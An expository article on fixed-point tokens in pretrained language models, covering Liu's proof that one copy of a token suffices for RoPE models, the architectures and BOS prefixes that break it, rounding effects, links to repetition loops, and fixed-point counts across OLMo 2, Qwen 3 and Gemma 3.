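# Fixed Points of Pretrained Language Models: Finding Tokens and Vectors That a Model Maps to Itself

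## What it means for a language model to map a token to itself

A fixed point of a function f is an input x that f returns unchanged, so f(x) = x. Squaring, for example, has the fixed points 0 and 1. A language model is also a function, which takes text and returns a prediction of what comes next. The simplest input is a single token, the unit of text that a model reads and writes, usually a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. If a model is given only one token and ranks that same token as the most likely to come next, it is a fixed-point token. A program that always picks the model's top prediction will then repeat the token at least once, and may keep repeating it forever.

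A few researchers have searched for such tokens, and for vectors with a similar property. Their main motive is a long-standing fault in language models, which sometimes repeat the same words in a loop until they reach a length limit.

### How a model gets from a token to a prediction

Every language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and represents each token as a vector of numbers, called its embedding. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) mostly uses Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model with 151,936 tokens and embeddings of 896 numbers each. Each token is therefore a point in an 896-dimensional space, and almost all of that space contains no tokens.

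To process a text, the model looks up each token's embedding and sends the embeddings through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, every layer adds an update to the vector at each position. Part of the update comes from attention, which mixes in information only from the same position and earlier ones. One run through all the layers is a forward pass. After the last layer, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary at each position. A function called the softmax turns the scores at each position into probabilities that add up to one, which form the output distribution. A text of n tokens therefore yields n output distributions.

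To generate text, a program has to pick a token from the distribution. Most chat services pick at random, in proportion to the probabilities, after adjusting them with a setting called temperature. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) gives the standard form, in which every logit is divided by the temperature before the softmax is applied. If two tokens were the only candidates and their logits differed by 1, the more likely one would have a probability of 73% at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5 and over 99.99% at temperature 0.1. As the temperature approaches zero, this probability approaches 100%. The limiting case is called greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, so the same input always gives the same next token.

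Jiacheng Liu (2025), in the blog post *Defying Transformers*, assumes greedy decoding when he looks for fixed-point tokens, because under random sampling one input has many possible outputs and "returned unchanged" has no definite meaning. Under this definition, a token is a fixed point if it ranks first among the candidates to follow itself, even if its probability is very small, as can happen with 150,000 candidates. Liu found some fixed-point tokens whose probability of following themselves is close to zero and others for which it is close to one.

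Developers first train a model to predict the next token over a huge body of text, which produces a base model. They can then train it further on instructions and good replies to produce an instruct model. An instruct model answers a request, where a base model would only continue the text, and it normally ends its answer with a special end-of-sequence token. Liu counted more fixed-point tokens in the base version of every model he tested than in its instruct version.

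The other distinction is whether the test token follows a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, a special marker that many models expect before any text. Liu's code gives the model the test token alone. This choice can matter a lot. In *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) found that a single BOS token strongly shifts a related measurement, upward in one model and downward in others.

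### The shift by one position

Liu writes the forward pass as a function T that maps a sequence of inputs to a sequence of outputs of the same length, and looks for an x with [x, x, …, x] = T([x, x, …, x]). This has the form x = f(x), applied to sequences, but the output at position i is a prediction of the token at position i + 1, made from the tokens up to and including i.

A sequence of two different tokens, [a, b], meets the bare definition of a fixed point if T([a, b]) = [a, b] under greedy decoding. But each output entry is the model's prediction of the next token, so the model predicts a after a, and b after [a, b]. Greedy decoding that starts from a therefore writes a as the second token, so it never produces [a, b].

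Conversely, a loop in greedy decoding need not be a sequence that the model maps to itself. Suppose greedy decoding from a produces a, b, a, b and so on. The model's outputs for the input [a, b, a, b] are then [b, a, b, a], which is the loop shifted by one place.

A sequence matches its own outputs when the output at each position i equals the token at position i. Greedy decoding generates the sequence from its first token when the output at each position i equals the token at position i + 1. Both conditions hold only if all neighbouring tokens are equal, so the sequence must be one repeated token. The search is therefore for tokens that repeat, rather than for famous sentences that a model has memorized.

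*Non-Halting Queries* (Hammouri, Derya and Sunar, 2024) treats longer loops as fixed points too. It chains c decoding steps into a single function, and a cycle of c tokens is a fixed point of that function. A fixed-point token is the case c = 1.

A model that predicts token t from the input [t] will not necessarily repeat t forever. After the first step the input is [t, t], and the next prediction could differ. Farid makes the more general point that the context grows with every token, so generation never returns to an earlier state, and a "loop" describes only the recent part of the text. There are two ways to avoid this problem.

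Rotary position embedding (RoPE) encodes position by rotating attention's query and key vectors but not its value vectors, which carry content forward. Liu proves that if a model with RoPE returns a token when given that token alone, it also returns it when given any number of copies. A theorem by Hammouri and colleagues applies to any model that reads at most the last w tokens. Once a cycle fills that window, the inputs start to repeat, so greedy decoding repeats its outputs. When b tokens precede a cycle of c tokens, the cycle continues forever if and only if the output is still cycling at length b + c + w.

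### Tokens, pairs and vectors

The literature uses the term "fixed point" for several objects, and results about one do not automatically carry over to another.

Liu's test feeds the model a single token t and checks whether t is also the most likely next token. Vera Zúñiga's *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* (2026) starts from the pair (t, t) instead. The token has the property of self-continuation if one forward pass gives t again as the most likely next token. Because of Liu's proof, the two tests should agree, apart from rounding, for a RoPE model with no BOS token. They can disagree in models that handle position differently, several of which are in Vera Zúñiga's set of nineteen. In other work he starts from random pairs of tokens, repeatedly applies a two-token map that takes the last two tokens and returns the most likely next one, and counts how many pairs end up on a token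 that repeats.

A fixed-point vector is a point in the embedding space that need not match any token's embedding. To compare the model's output distribution with the input vector, Liu converts the distribution into a vector by multiplying each token's embedding by the probability the model gives that token and adding up the results. A vector x is a fixed point if this weighted average equals x. The definition doesn't need greedy decoding because it doesn't require choosing a single token. Jones feeds the same kind of average back into a model after a fixed chat prompt. He connects the two definitions by noting that as the temperature goes to zero, the average approaches the embedding of the top token, and the procedure becomes greedy decoding for that prompt.

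Mapping a token to itself is different from copying on request. An instruct model that writes "blah" ten times when told to is following an instruction, and a different word would have worked as well. Liu's test has no instruction and no earlier repetition to continue, so the repeated prediction comes from the one token and the model's weights. The two behaviors may also rely on different mechanisms. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), cited in Vera Zúñiga's paper on prompts, found that repetition in copying tasks relies on a dedicated set of attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, while repetition that arises on its own appears early in training and has no such clear circuit. Their study did not measure fixed points, so it supports the distinction but doesn't show what causes fixed-point tokens.

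### Text that falls into loops

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) made the repetition problem widely known. It showed that decoding methods that aim for the most probable text tend to produce bland or incoherent writing that gets stuck in loops, even with models that do well on other language tasks. The paper proposed nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling, which draws each token at random from the smallest set of top tokens whose total probability reaches a chosen threshold.

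The problem is less common than it was then, but it persists, and its frequency depends heavily on the model and settings. The highest recent rates come from small reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave open reasoning models problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition, and sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures. They counted a response as looping if any run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76% of responses and a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which was trained on the output of QwQ-32B, looped in 30%, while QwQ-32B itself looped in 4%. Several ordinary instruct models rarely looped.

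Loops are less common under everyday settings. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) reports that, with default sampling, Qwen3-4B looped in none of its generations when prompted for prose and in 21% when prompted for structured output. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 7% and 16%. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) sampled three instruct models of seven to eight billion parameters at temperature 0.7 and found that only a few percent of responses degenerated. Larger models loop less, but *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) still found verbatim looping in compressed versions of open models with 70 and 120 billion parameters. These researchers were evaluating their own remedy, and compression tends to make repetition worse, so their rates may not apply to the uncompressed models.

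Chen and Wang also provide the closest link between such loops and fixed points. They ask when a loop that has already started becomes inescapable. Under greedy decoding, a position in the loop is locked when the model gives the loop's next token a higher probability than any other token. For a loop of one token with nothing before it, this condition is the definition of a fixed-point token.

Under random sampling, the size of the probability also matters. The chance that a loop continues for several more steps is the product of the chances at each step. A token that follows itself with a probability of 50% at each step has about a one in a thousand chance of repeating ten more times, while at 99% the chance is about 90%. Top-p sampling can make the repetition certain. With a threshold of 0.9, a token whose probability reaches 0.9 is the only candidate left.

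The loops that people run into mostly repeat phrases or whole lines, and they start after a prompt and some sensible text. Nobody has shown that a model with many fixed-point tokens also loops more in ordinary use. Vera Zúñiga (2026) notes in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* that the relation between his two-token measurement and repetition in generated text is not established, and that a model without fixed points in his census may still loop. Fixed-point tokens are best thought of as the simplest case of a loop, which makes them easy to define and count but not necessarily a good proxy for the loops people run into.

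### Where the search came from, and how far to trust it

Liu writes that he had the idea more than four years before his post, just after starting his doctorate. His first experiments did not work. Most language models at the time used additive position encodings, which add a different vector to the embedding at each position, so the same token enters the network as a different vector depending on where it appears. A token that the model mapped to itself at the first position could therefore fail to map to itself at the second. RoPE removed this obstacle, and he returned to the question once it became common. He calls the work a pet project, done for fun and out of curiosity, and published the results with his code in October 2025.

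The direct literature is small, consisting mainly of Liu's post, which was not peer reviewed, and four preprints from August and September 2026 by Nicolás Vera Zúñiga, an independent researcher in Chile. To his credit, he reports failed hypotheses at length. In the earliest preprint, *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure* (2026), he usefully warns that a sharp, fully reproducible transition in one of his measurements came from the procedure and revealed nothing about any model. The paper by Hammouri and colleagues was peer reviewed, at a 2025 IEEE conference on secure machine learning, but it addresses a security problem, in which inputs built around repeated tokens can keep a model generating without end. Jones's preprint of October 2026 studies feedback of averaged embeddings in far more mathematical detail than Liu's post, but always after a chat prompt.

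The direct searches have no known independent replication. Vera Zúñiga's sweep over whole vocabularies is the closest to a repeat of Liu's, but it uses pairs of tokens and mostly different models. Each count therefore depends on one person's code. The work on repetition in generated text is better supported, because many research groups have measured it over years.

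## Why one token can stand for any number of repetitions

Liu is looking for tokens that a model repeats forever, but his program runs the model on only one copy of each token. *Defying Transformers* proves that one copy is enough for a RoPE model. The proof relies on two properties of attention, and some recent models lack one or both.

### The proof, one layer at a time

If the input is n copies of one token, the first layer receives n identical vectors, because RoPE adds nothing to the embeddings. The proof shows that a layer whose input vectors are all identical also returns vectors that are identical to each other, so they stay identical to each other through every layer.

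Most parts of a layer process each position separately. Normalization rescales each position's vector, the feed-forward network transforms it, and the residual connection adds a part's input to its output at each position. So if every position has the same input vector, every position also has the same output vector after each of these parts.

Attention is the only part that combines positions. From the incoming vector at each position it computes a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at position i with the key at position j gives a score, for every j up to and including i, and the softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to one. If position i gives the weights a₁, a₂, …, aᵢ to positions 1 to i, its attention output is

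o = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aᵢvᵢ

RoPE rotates only queries and keys, so the weights can differ from one position to the next, but identical inputs still have identical values. If v is that common value, the sum becomes

o = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aᵢ)v = v

Position 2 may split its attention 60 to 40, and position 3 may split it 70, 20 and 10, but both end up with v. A lone token can attend only to itself, so it ends up with v too. So every copy in the run leaves the layer with the same vector as a lone copy would.

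The model therefore gives the same output probabilities after n copies of x as after one copy. If x ranks first after one copy, it ranks first after any number, so T([x]) = [x] implies T([x, x, …, x]) = [x, x, …, x].

Liu states the result for fixed points, but the argument applies to every token and to the whole output distribution, so repeating a token that is not a fixed point cannot make it one. Language models usually assign a higher probability to continuing a pattern the longer it has gone on, but here one "blah" and a hundred copies of "blah" give exactly the same prediction.

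Under random sampling, the token therefore follows itself with the same probability p at every step of the run. The average number of further copies is p/(1 − p), which is 1 when p is 50% and 99 when p is 99%.

### One copy or two

For n = 2, the proof shows that the prediction after (t, t) equals the prediction after t. For a RoPE model with no BOS token, Vera Zúñiga's pair test and Liu's single-copy test therefore find the same tokens. When a token fails, both tests give the same replacement.

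If a trajectory of the two-token map settles on one repeating token t, the model predicts t after the pair (t, t). By the equality, it also predicts t after a single t, so t is a fixed-point token. Liu's test, which tries every token once, therefore finds every token on which a trajectory can settle, but it doesn't measure how many starting pairs lead to each one. This argument requires running the map with no prefix, as Vera Zúñiga does.

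The one-token and pair tests can give different results for those of his nineteen models that the proof does not cover. These include GPT-Neo, which adds learned position vectors to its embeddings, and four recurrent models from the RWKV and Mamba families.

### Which architectures the proof covers

The proof works for any position encoding that changes only the attention scores. One example is ALiBi, which lowers each score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. *When Attention Goes Blind* (2026) shows that this penalty can become so large that the softmax rounds some weights to zero. This doesn't change the attention output for a run of identical tokens, because the remaining weights still add up to one and every value vector is the same.

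The argument fails for models with additive position encodings, because the copies of the token are already different vectors when they enter the first layer. A token that passes the test with a single copy might still repeat forever, but a researcher would have to test every length up to the model's limit to establish this.

Recurrent models break the proof for a different reason. They carry a state that each new token updates, rather than attending to earlier positions. Suppose, for example, that the state is a single number, and each copy of the token multiplies it by 0.9 and adds 1. Starting from zero, the state is 1 after one copy, 1.9 after two and 2.71 after three, and it slowly approaches 10. The model's prediction can keep changing as long as the state does. The proof also fails for a model with a single recurrent layer in a stack of attention layers.

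Some current transformers use RoPE but still fall outside the proof, because their attention weights do not add up to one. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes an extra term in the denominator of each attention head's softmax. In an ordinary softmax, the weight on position j is exp(sⱼ) divided by the sum of exp(s) over all visible positions. These models add exp(z) to that sum, where z is a number learned in training. The extra term does not correspond to any token, so a head can give almost no weight to all the visible tokens combined.

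For n copies that all have the score s, the weights now add up to n/(n + exp(z − s)). If z equals s, the total is 1/2 for one copy, 2/3 for two and 10/11 for ten. The attention output is v times this total, so it grows with each copy and gives the model a rough count of them. The prediction after (t, t) can therefore differ from the prediction after t. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context* (2026) proves more generally that attention with the extra term equals ordinary attention multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1, which depends on how the combined scores compare with the learned number.

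*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the same kind of learned term. The models' attention also breaks the proof's other condition, because a single vector serves as both key and value, and RoPE rotates part of it. To compensate, the models rotate the attention output back by the query's position, which leaves part of each value rotated by an amount that depends on its distance from the query. At position 3 of a run of identical tokens, the output can therefore mix versions of v rotated for distances of 0, 1 and 2, whereas a lone token receives v unrotated.

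Xiaomi also uses the learned term. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash alongside gpt-oss as a model with a learned number in the denominator, and Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro* page mentions a learnable attention-sink bias in the later model. The families Liu tested (OLMo 2, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3) use RoPE with an ordinary softmax, so his shortcut is valid for them. Anyone who runs his code on a newer model should first check that model's attention formula.

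### Rounding error

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round after almost every operation. The rounded weights may not add up to exactly one, and the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms. Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, illustrate the effect of order with a tiny number format that can represent 8 and 10 but not 9. Adding 1 and 4 gives 5, and adding another 5 gives 10. If 4 and 5 are added first, their sum rounds to 8, and adding 1 gives 9, which rounds to 8 again.

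The vectors at different positions in a run are therefore only nearly identical. The differences rarely change the prediction when the top token leads by a wide margin, but they can when two tokens are almost tied. Liu's fixed-point tokens with probabilities close to zero are probably the most susceptible, because thousands of other tokens can have similar probabilities.

To measure how sensitive the top prediction is to rounding, Vera Zúñiga ran the same weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, and in float32, a more precise 32-bit format. Among tokens that do not continue themselves, the switch changed the top prediction for 2% in one model and 80% in another. Most of the changed predictions were near-ties. In the pair of runs where he compared the fixed points themselves, the switch changed none of them across 3,471 test strings. He also found that grouping the tokens into different batches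 changed 163 of 3,683 top predictions in bfloat16 and none of 18,254 in float32.

These comparisons vary the number format or the batch, not the number of copies, so they give only indirect evidence about long runs of a repeated token. They suggest that such changes affect the list of fixed-point tokens less than the list of where other tokens lead. Liu used 32-bit numbers throughout.

Rounding is a bigger problem for fixed-point vectors than for fixed-point tokens. A program that decodes tokens looks up the chosen token's exact embedding at each step, which discards any small error in the output. If the program instead feeds the output vector straight back into the model, the error goes back in too and can grow.

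### A prefix in front of the run

A BOS token breaks the proof even in a RoPE model with an ordinary softmax, because its value vector differs from that of the repeated token. Call the BOS token's value b and its share of the attention w. The last copy in the run then receives

o = wb + (1 − w)v

The share w depends on the number of copies, so the output does too.

If the BOS token and all n copies have equal scores, the BOS token receives 1/(n + 1) of the attention, which is half after one copy and a third after two. In practice, the BOS token often scores much higher than other tokens, which makes it an attention sink. If its score exceeds that of each copy by g, its share is exp(g)/(exp(g) + n). For a gap of 5, exp(g) is about 148, so the BOS token receives about 148/(148 + n) of the attention, which is still 13% after 1,000 copies.

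| Copies of the token | BOS share, equal scores | BOS share, score higher by 5 | BOS share, score higher by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 93.7% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 59.7% | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 12.9% | 95.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1.5% | 68.8% |

The BOS token's share of the attention falls to half only when there are exp(g) copies, so each additional point in the gap g multiplies that number by about 2.7. This calculation is simplified because RoPE makes scores vary with distance and the gap differs between heads. The copies also stop being identical after the first layer, since each has mixed in a different amount of the BOS token.

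These differences let the model detect that a token is repeating, so a token may fail after one copy and pass after five, or the reverse. A longer prefix, such as a chat prompt, has the same effect but involves more vectors. A result from the bare test therefore does not carry over to a short run after a prompt.

### Enough copies outweigh any fixed prefix

The BOS token's share falls toward zero in every column of the table. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) turns this observation into a theorem about whole networks. When any fixed prefix of k tokens is followed by n copies of x, the model's vector for the last copy approaches its vector for a single x with nothing before it as n grows without limit.

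The theorem requires the prefix to keep its length while the run grows. The position encoding must act only on queries and keys, and its effect must be bounded. RoPE meets both conditions. The theorem as stated does not cover ALiBi, whose penalty on distant tokens has no upper limit, although that penalty should only make the prefix's influence fade faster. Each layer must also be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a change in its input changes its output by at most a fixed multiple of that change. Yona and colleagues argue that real transformers meet this condition because a finite vocabulary confines their vectors to a bounded region.

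For one layer, the proof starts from a limit on how much attention a single token can receive. If δ is the largest possible difference between two scores, no token among the n copies and the prefix can have a weight above exp(δ)/n. The attention output differs from v only through the prefix, and the k prefix tokens together have a weight of at most k·exp(δ)/n. If r is the length of the longest value vector, the difference is therefore at most

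2rk·exp(δ)/n

This bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Without a prefix (k = 0), it is zero for every n, so Liu's result is a special case.

The paper extends the result to many layers by arguing that if the last copy's vector is close to its limit after one layer, it stays close after the next, by continuity. As printed, this step has a gap because it compares only the vectors at the last position. Attention in the next layer also uses the vectors of earlier copies, and those just after the prefix may still be far from the limit.

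The paper's bound is enough to fix this. After one layer, the mth copy is off by at most C/m for some constant C. In the next layer, each copy has a weight of at most exp(δ)/n, so all the copies together contribute an error of at most C·exp(δ)·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)/n. The sum in brackets grows like log n, so the error bound goes to zero as n grows. Each further layer adds another logarithmic factor, which slows the convergence but does not prevent it.

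Yona and colleagues also tested the effect in LLaMA-2. They gave the model a BOS token, a short prefix and up to 500 copies of a token, and compared the first attention layer's output with its output for a single copy without BOS. For "cat", "dog", "the" and "bla", the difference shrank as the number of copies grew. This supports the one-layer result but doesn't establish how fast the final prediction converges. In their other tests, it took hundreds to thousands of copies to activate the neurons behind attention sinks.

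The theorem implies that Liu's bare test, whose input contains nothing but one token, also determines the eventual outcome for every prompt. Suppose t is a fixed-point token that leads the runner-up by some margin. After any prefix, a long enough run of t brings the model's prediction so close to its bare prediction that t ranks first, and greedy decoding then continues the run. If another token leads in the bare test, that token eventually overtakes t, even if the prompt contains a firm instruction to repeat t. In either case, the required run may be longer than the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can read.

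The conclusion does not hold for models with a learned term in the softmax denominator. In these models, the attention weight on a lone token is always below one, but the total weight on a run of copies approaches one as the run grows. The result for a long run therefore approaches a different value from the lone token's result, so the bare test no longer predicts it.

### Loops that fill the context window

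The theorem by Hammouri and colleagues assumes nothing about the architecture, but it requires observing a longer output. It applies when the model reads only the last w tokens, so that greedy decoding always continues a given window in the same way.

Suppose that w is 4 and the window contains a, b, a, b. If the model writes a and then b, the window again contains a, b, a, b, and the same two steps repeat forever. Filling the window with the pattern is not enough, because the model might write a different token next. The theorem therefore requires a cycle of c tokens to persist for c + w tokens, which fills the window and completes one more cycle. For a single repeated token, w + 1 copies are enough.

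The same reasoning shows that any output that never stops must eventually enter a cycle, because there are only finitely many possible windows. A vocabulary of 151,936 tokens gives about 23 billion pairs, so every trajectory of the two-token map eventually repeats. For a window of thousands of tokens, there are so many possible windows that the guarantee has no practical value.

Rounding can force a cycle even when there is no window. In the tiny number format of Ahvonen and colleagues, a running sum of 1s stops growing at 8, because 8 + 1 rounds back to 8. Beyond a certain count, adding more copies of a number doesn't change the sum. They use this fact to prove that if an encoder–decoder transformer generates text without end, it eventually enters a loop in which no token appears twice. Encoder–decoder transformers process the input text in a separate part of the network. The proof assumes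 no position encodings, so it does not cover the RoPE models in Liu's search.

A moving window also removes the difficulty with the BOS token, because once a run of t fills the window, the BOS token has dropped out and only copies of t remain. If the program recomputes the window from scratch at each step, Liu's proof applies exactly, and a RoPE model with an ordinary softmax continues the run if and only if t is a fixed-point token. Many programs stop generating when the window is full, before the BOS token drops out.

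## Testing every token in the vocabulary

For a RoPE model with an ordinary softmax, one copy of a token is enough, so a complete search needs only one test per vocabulary entry. *Defying Transformers* gives a short sketch of Liu's program, which works as follows:

1. Load the model with 32-bit weights and put it in evaluation mode. This turns off dropout, a training technique that randomly zeroes some of the network's numbers and would make results vary between runs.
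2. Give the model the first token in the vocabulary as its entire input.
3. Read the logits at that single position, one for each token the model can output.
4. If the input token has the highest logit, add it to the list.
5. Do the same for every other token in the vocabulary.

The program can skip the softmax because softmax doesn't change the ranking. Apart from rounding errors, the resulting list contains exactly the tested tokens that are fixed points.

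The loop runs over the tokenizer's base vocabulary. In Hugging Face's library, which the sketch appears to use, this normally excludes control tokens that developers add separately. For Qwen 3, the loop should cover the 151,643 ordinary tokens that Qwen's *Key Concepts* describes and skip markers such as the one that ends a document. The model can still predict the skipped markers because its output includes a score for each one.

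Testing every token takes little compute. A forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so testing 151,643 tokens on a 14-billion-parameter model takes about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations. A graphics processor that does 20 trillion operations per second needs three and a half minutes if it handles many tokens in parallel. The sketch is slower because it tests one token at a time, so the processor has to read all 56 gigabytes of weights for each token. At two terabytes per second, that takes a little over an hour. Testing every pair of tokens would take about two years even in parallel, so a search over pairs has to rely on samples.

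A token passes the test only if the model receives it and predicts exactly the same token. Vocabularies often contain the same word with and without a leading space, and Gemma's *Tokenizer* page uses "hello" and " hello" as an example of two different tokens. In "blah blah blah", every "blah" after the first has a leading space. A model that receives "blah" without the space may therefore predict the version with the space and then repeat that one forever. A reader would see the same word repeating from the start, but only the version with the space would count as a fixed-point token.

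### The counts

Liu tested ten pairs of base and instruct models with up to 14 billion parameters. OLMo 2 comes from the Allen Institute for AI, Qwen 3 from Alibaba and Gemma 3 from Google DeepMind. The table adds each count's share of the vocabulary, based on vocabulary sizes of 100,352 tokens for OLMo 2, 151,643 for Qwen 3 and 262,144 for Gemma 3.

| Model | Base | Share | Instruct | Share | Base ÷ instruct |
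|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 54 | 0.054% | 25 | 0.025% | 2.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 101 | 0.101% | 15 | 0.015% | 6.7 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 95 | 0.095% | 36 | 0.036% | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 160 | 0.106% | 3 | 0.002% | 53 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 925 | 0.610% | 10 | 0.007% | 93 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 651 | 0.429% | 13 | 0.009% | 50 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 802 | 0.529% | 20 | 0.013% | 40 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 866 | 0.571% | 8 | 0.005% | 108 |
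| Gemma 3 270M | 111,828 | 42.7% | 60,086 | 22.9% | 1.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 217,240 | 82.9% | 118,373 | 45.2% | 1.8 |

Every model tested has some fixed-point tokens. They are rare outside Gemma, at most about one token in 160. Qwen 3 0.6B has 59 more of them than OLMo 2 7B, but its vocabulary is about 1.5 times as large, so fixed-point tokens make up almost the same share of both vocabularies.

Liu concludes from the counts that base models have more fixed-point tokens than instruct models, that bigger models tend to have more than smaller ones, and that Gemma 3 1B has far more than other models of similar size. The table clearly supports the first and third conclusions, but only weakly supports the second.

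### Base and instruct models

In all ten pairs, the base model has more fixed-point tokens than the instruction-trained model. The pairs are not independent tests, because models in the same family share much of their training data and methods. The size of the drop depends mostly on the family. Instruction training cuts the count by a factor of 2 to 7 in OLMo 2, a factor of 40 to 108 in Qwen 3, and a factor of slightly less than 2 in Gemma 3.

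Liu suggests that a fall in the number of fixed points after later training may be linked to base models' greater tendency to repeat themselves. The format of the training data is another possible reason. In the chats used for Qwen's later training, a special marker opens every turn, so a lone word with nothing before it never appears. A fall in the count might then mostly reflect how the model handles an unfamiliar input. Listing the tokens that the model now predicts in place of the lost fixed points would help test this explanation. For example, if most were end-of-turn markers, the model would be treating the lone word as a finished message.

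Vera Zúñiga found that one instruction-tuning step raised a model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, by 60.5 points without changing the model's class in his two-token census. This is compatible with Liu's result because the class depends on where random starts end up, and one dominant fixed point can remain while hundreds of others disappear.

Anyone repeating the comparison also has to work out which models Liu used. Most of Liu's "instruct" Qwen models are presumably the original Qwen 3 chat models, which have a step-by-step thinking mode that can be switched on and off. Qwen doesn't label these models "Instruct", a name it reserves for models that only follow instructions.

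### Model size

Liu calls the size pattern "quite counter-intuitive", but the evidence for it is weak. The smallest base model in each family has the fewest fixed-point tokens, but there is little sign of a trend beyond that. The Qwen 3 base counts are 160, 925, 651, 802 and 866 in order of size, so the second-smallest model has the most. The OLMo 2 base count drops slightly from 7B to 13B. Among the instruct models, Qwen 3 14B has fewer fixed-point tokens than the 1.7B model, and OLMo 2 7B has fewer than the 1B model. Across the whole table, the count rises in 10 of the 14 steps from one size to the next within a family.

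The Qwen models differ in more than size. The 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B models use one embedding matrix for both input and output, while the 8B and 14B models use separate matrices. Gemma 3 would be the best family for a further test because its counts are so large, but Liu tried only its two smallest models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) also lists 4B, 12B and 27B models. A comparison across the family would also be confounded, because the training data grows from 2 trillion tokens for the 1B model to 14 trillion for the 27B model.

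If the pattern were real, it would be another reason not to use these counts to measure looping in ordinary text, where larger models loop less.

### Confident and marginal fixed-point tokens

Each count gives every fixed-point token equal weight, whether it ranks first by a large or a tiny margin. With 151,936 candidates, a token can rank first with a probability of only about 0.0007%. Liu found both large and tiny margins in one model, Qwen 3 8B Instruct.

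The probability and the lead over the runner-up measure different things. The lead is easiest to express as the margin, the difference between the two logits, which equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The table below uses four invented tokens. Its last two columns give each token's probability of following itself at lower temperatures, assuming the remaining probability is spread thinly across many other tokens.

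| Token | Own probability | Runner-up | Margin | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 0.5% | 5.3 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| B | 40% | 39% | 0.03 | 51% | 53% |
| C | 0.2% | 0.002% | 4.6 | 17% | over 99.9% |
| D | 0.002% | 0.0019% | 0.05 | 0.002% | 0.002% |

All four pass Liu's test, but only A almost always repeats under ordinary random sampling. C almost never repeats at temperature 1 but almost always does at temperature 0.25, because it is a hundred times as likely as any single competitor. D is only nominally the most likely token to follow itself. A token with a 39% chance of following itself fails the test if another token has a 40% chance, even though it repeats far more often than C or D at temperature 1.

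A probability threshold would make the count more relevant to sampling. With a threshold of 50%, every token that passes is a fixed-point token, because no other token can have a higher probability. Such a token also repeats at least once more on average. This threshold would keep A and drop the other three.

A margin threshold would instead remove tokens that rounding or a small change to the input could move out of first place. It would keep A and C and drop B and D. Vera Zúñiga's data suggest that such a threshold could change the results a lot. On 3,471 common strings, mostly frequent words, the fixed-point tokens of Pythia-410M and Mamba-370M differed in 661 cases. When the winner had to be at least 2.7 times as likely as the runner-up (a margin of 1), they differed in 316.

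Liu's post doesn't break the counts down by probability, so we can't tell how either threshold would change them. The gap between base and instruct models could shrink or grow. For example, if most of the 802 fixed-point tokens in the base version of Qwen 3 8B resemble D, the base and instruct models may have similar numbers of confident fixed points.

This matters most for Gemma, whose count of 217,240 tokens could come from either of two behaviors. The model could be copying its input, giving each of these tokens a 99% chance of following itself. Its predictions could also be close to uniform, with only a slight lean toward the token it has just read and a typical probability of 0.01%.

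### Why Gemma 3 might be so different

Among base models, the lowest Gemma 3 count is 121 times the highest count in the other two families, and among instruct models it is about 1,700 times the highest.

Unusual vocabulary entries account for few of these fixed points. *Gemma 3 tokenizer vocabulary, as reviewable text (.spm)*, a listing on Hugging Face, lists 255,474 of the 262,144 entries as normal pieces of text and the other 6,670 as user-defined entries, single bytes and special tokens. Even if all 6,670 were fixed points, 210,570 normal tokens, or 82% of them, would be too.

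Attention scores cannot be the direct cause either. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* describes several changes to attention, including layers that attend only to nearby tokens, normalized queries and keys, and a different RoPE frequency in some layers. These changes all affect how attention is divided among tokens, so they have no effect in the test, where a lone token's attention weight is always 1. They could still have influenced the model's parameters during training.

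That leaves several plausible causes, none of which anyone has tested.

Liu's sketch omits the BOS token, which makes the test input abnormal for Gemma. Gemma's technical report specifies that text starts with BOS for both base and instruct models, and that users must add it explicitly. Gemma's documentation warns that forgetting special tokens can significantly affect the model's quality.

The same input is normal for Qwen 3. Qwen uses no BOS token in training and places a marker only after each document, so ordinary tokens regularly appear at the start of a training sequence. OLMo 2 has no separate BOS token, and its configuration uses the end-of-sequence token instead.

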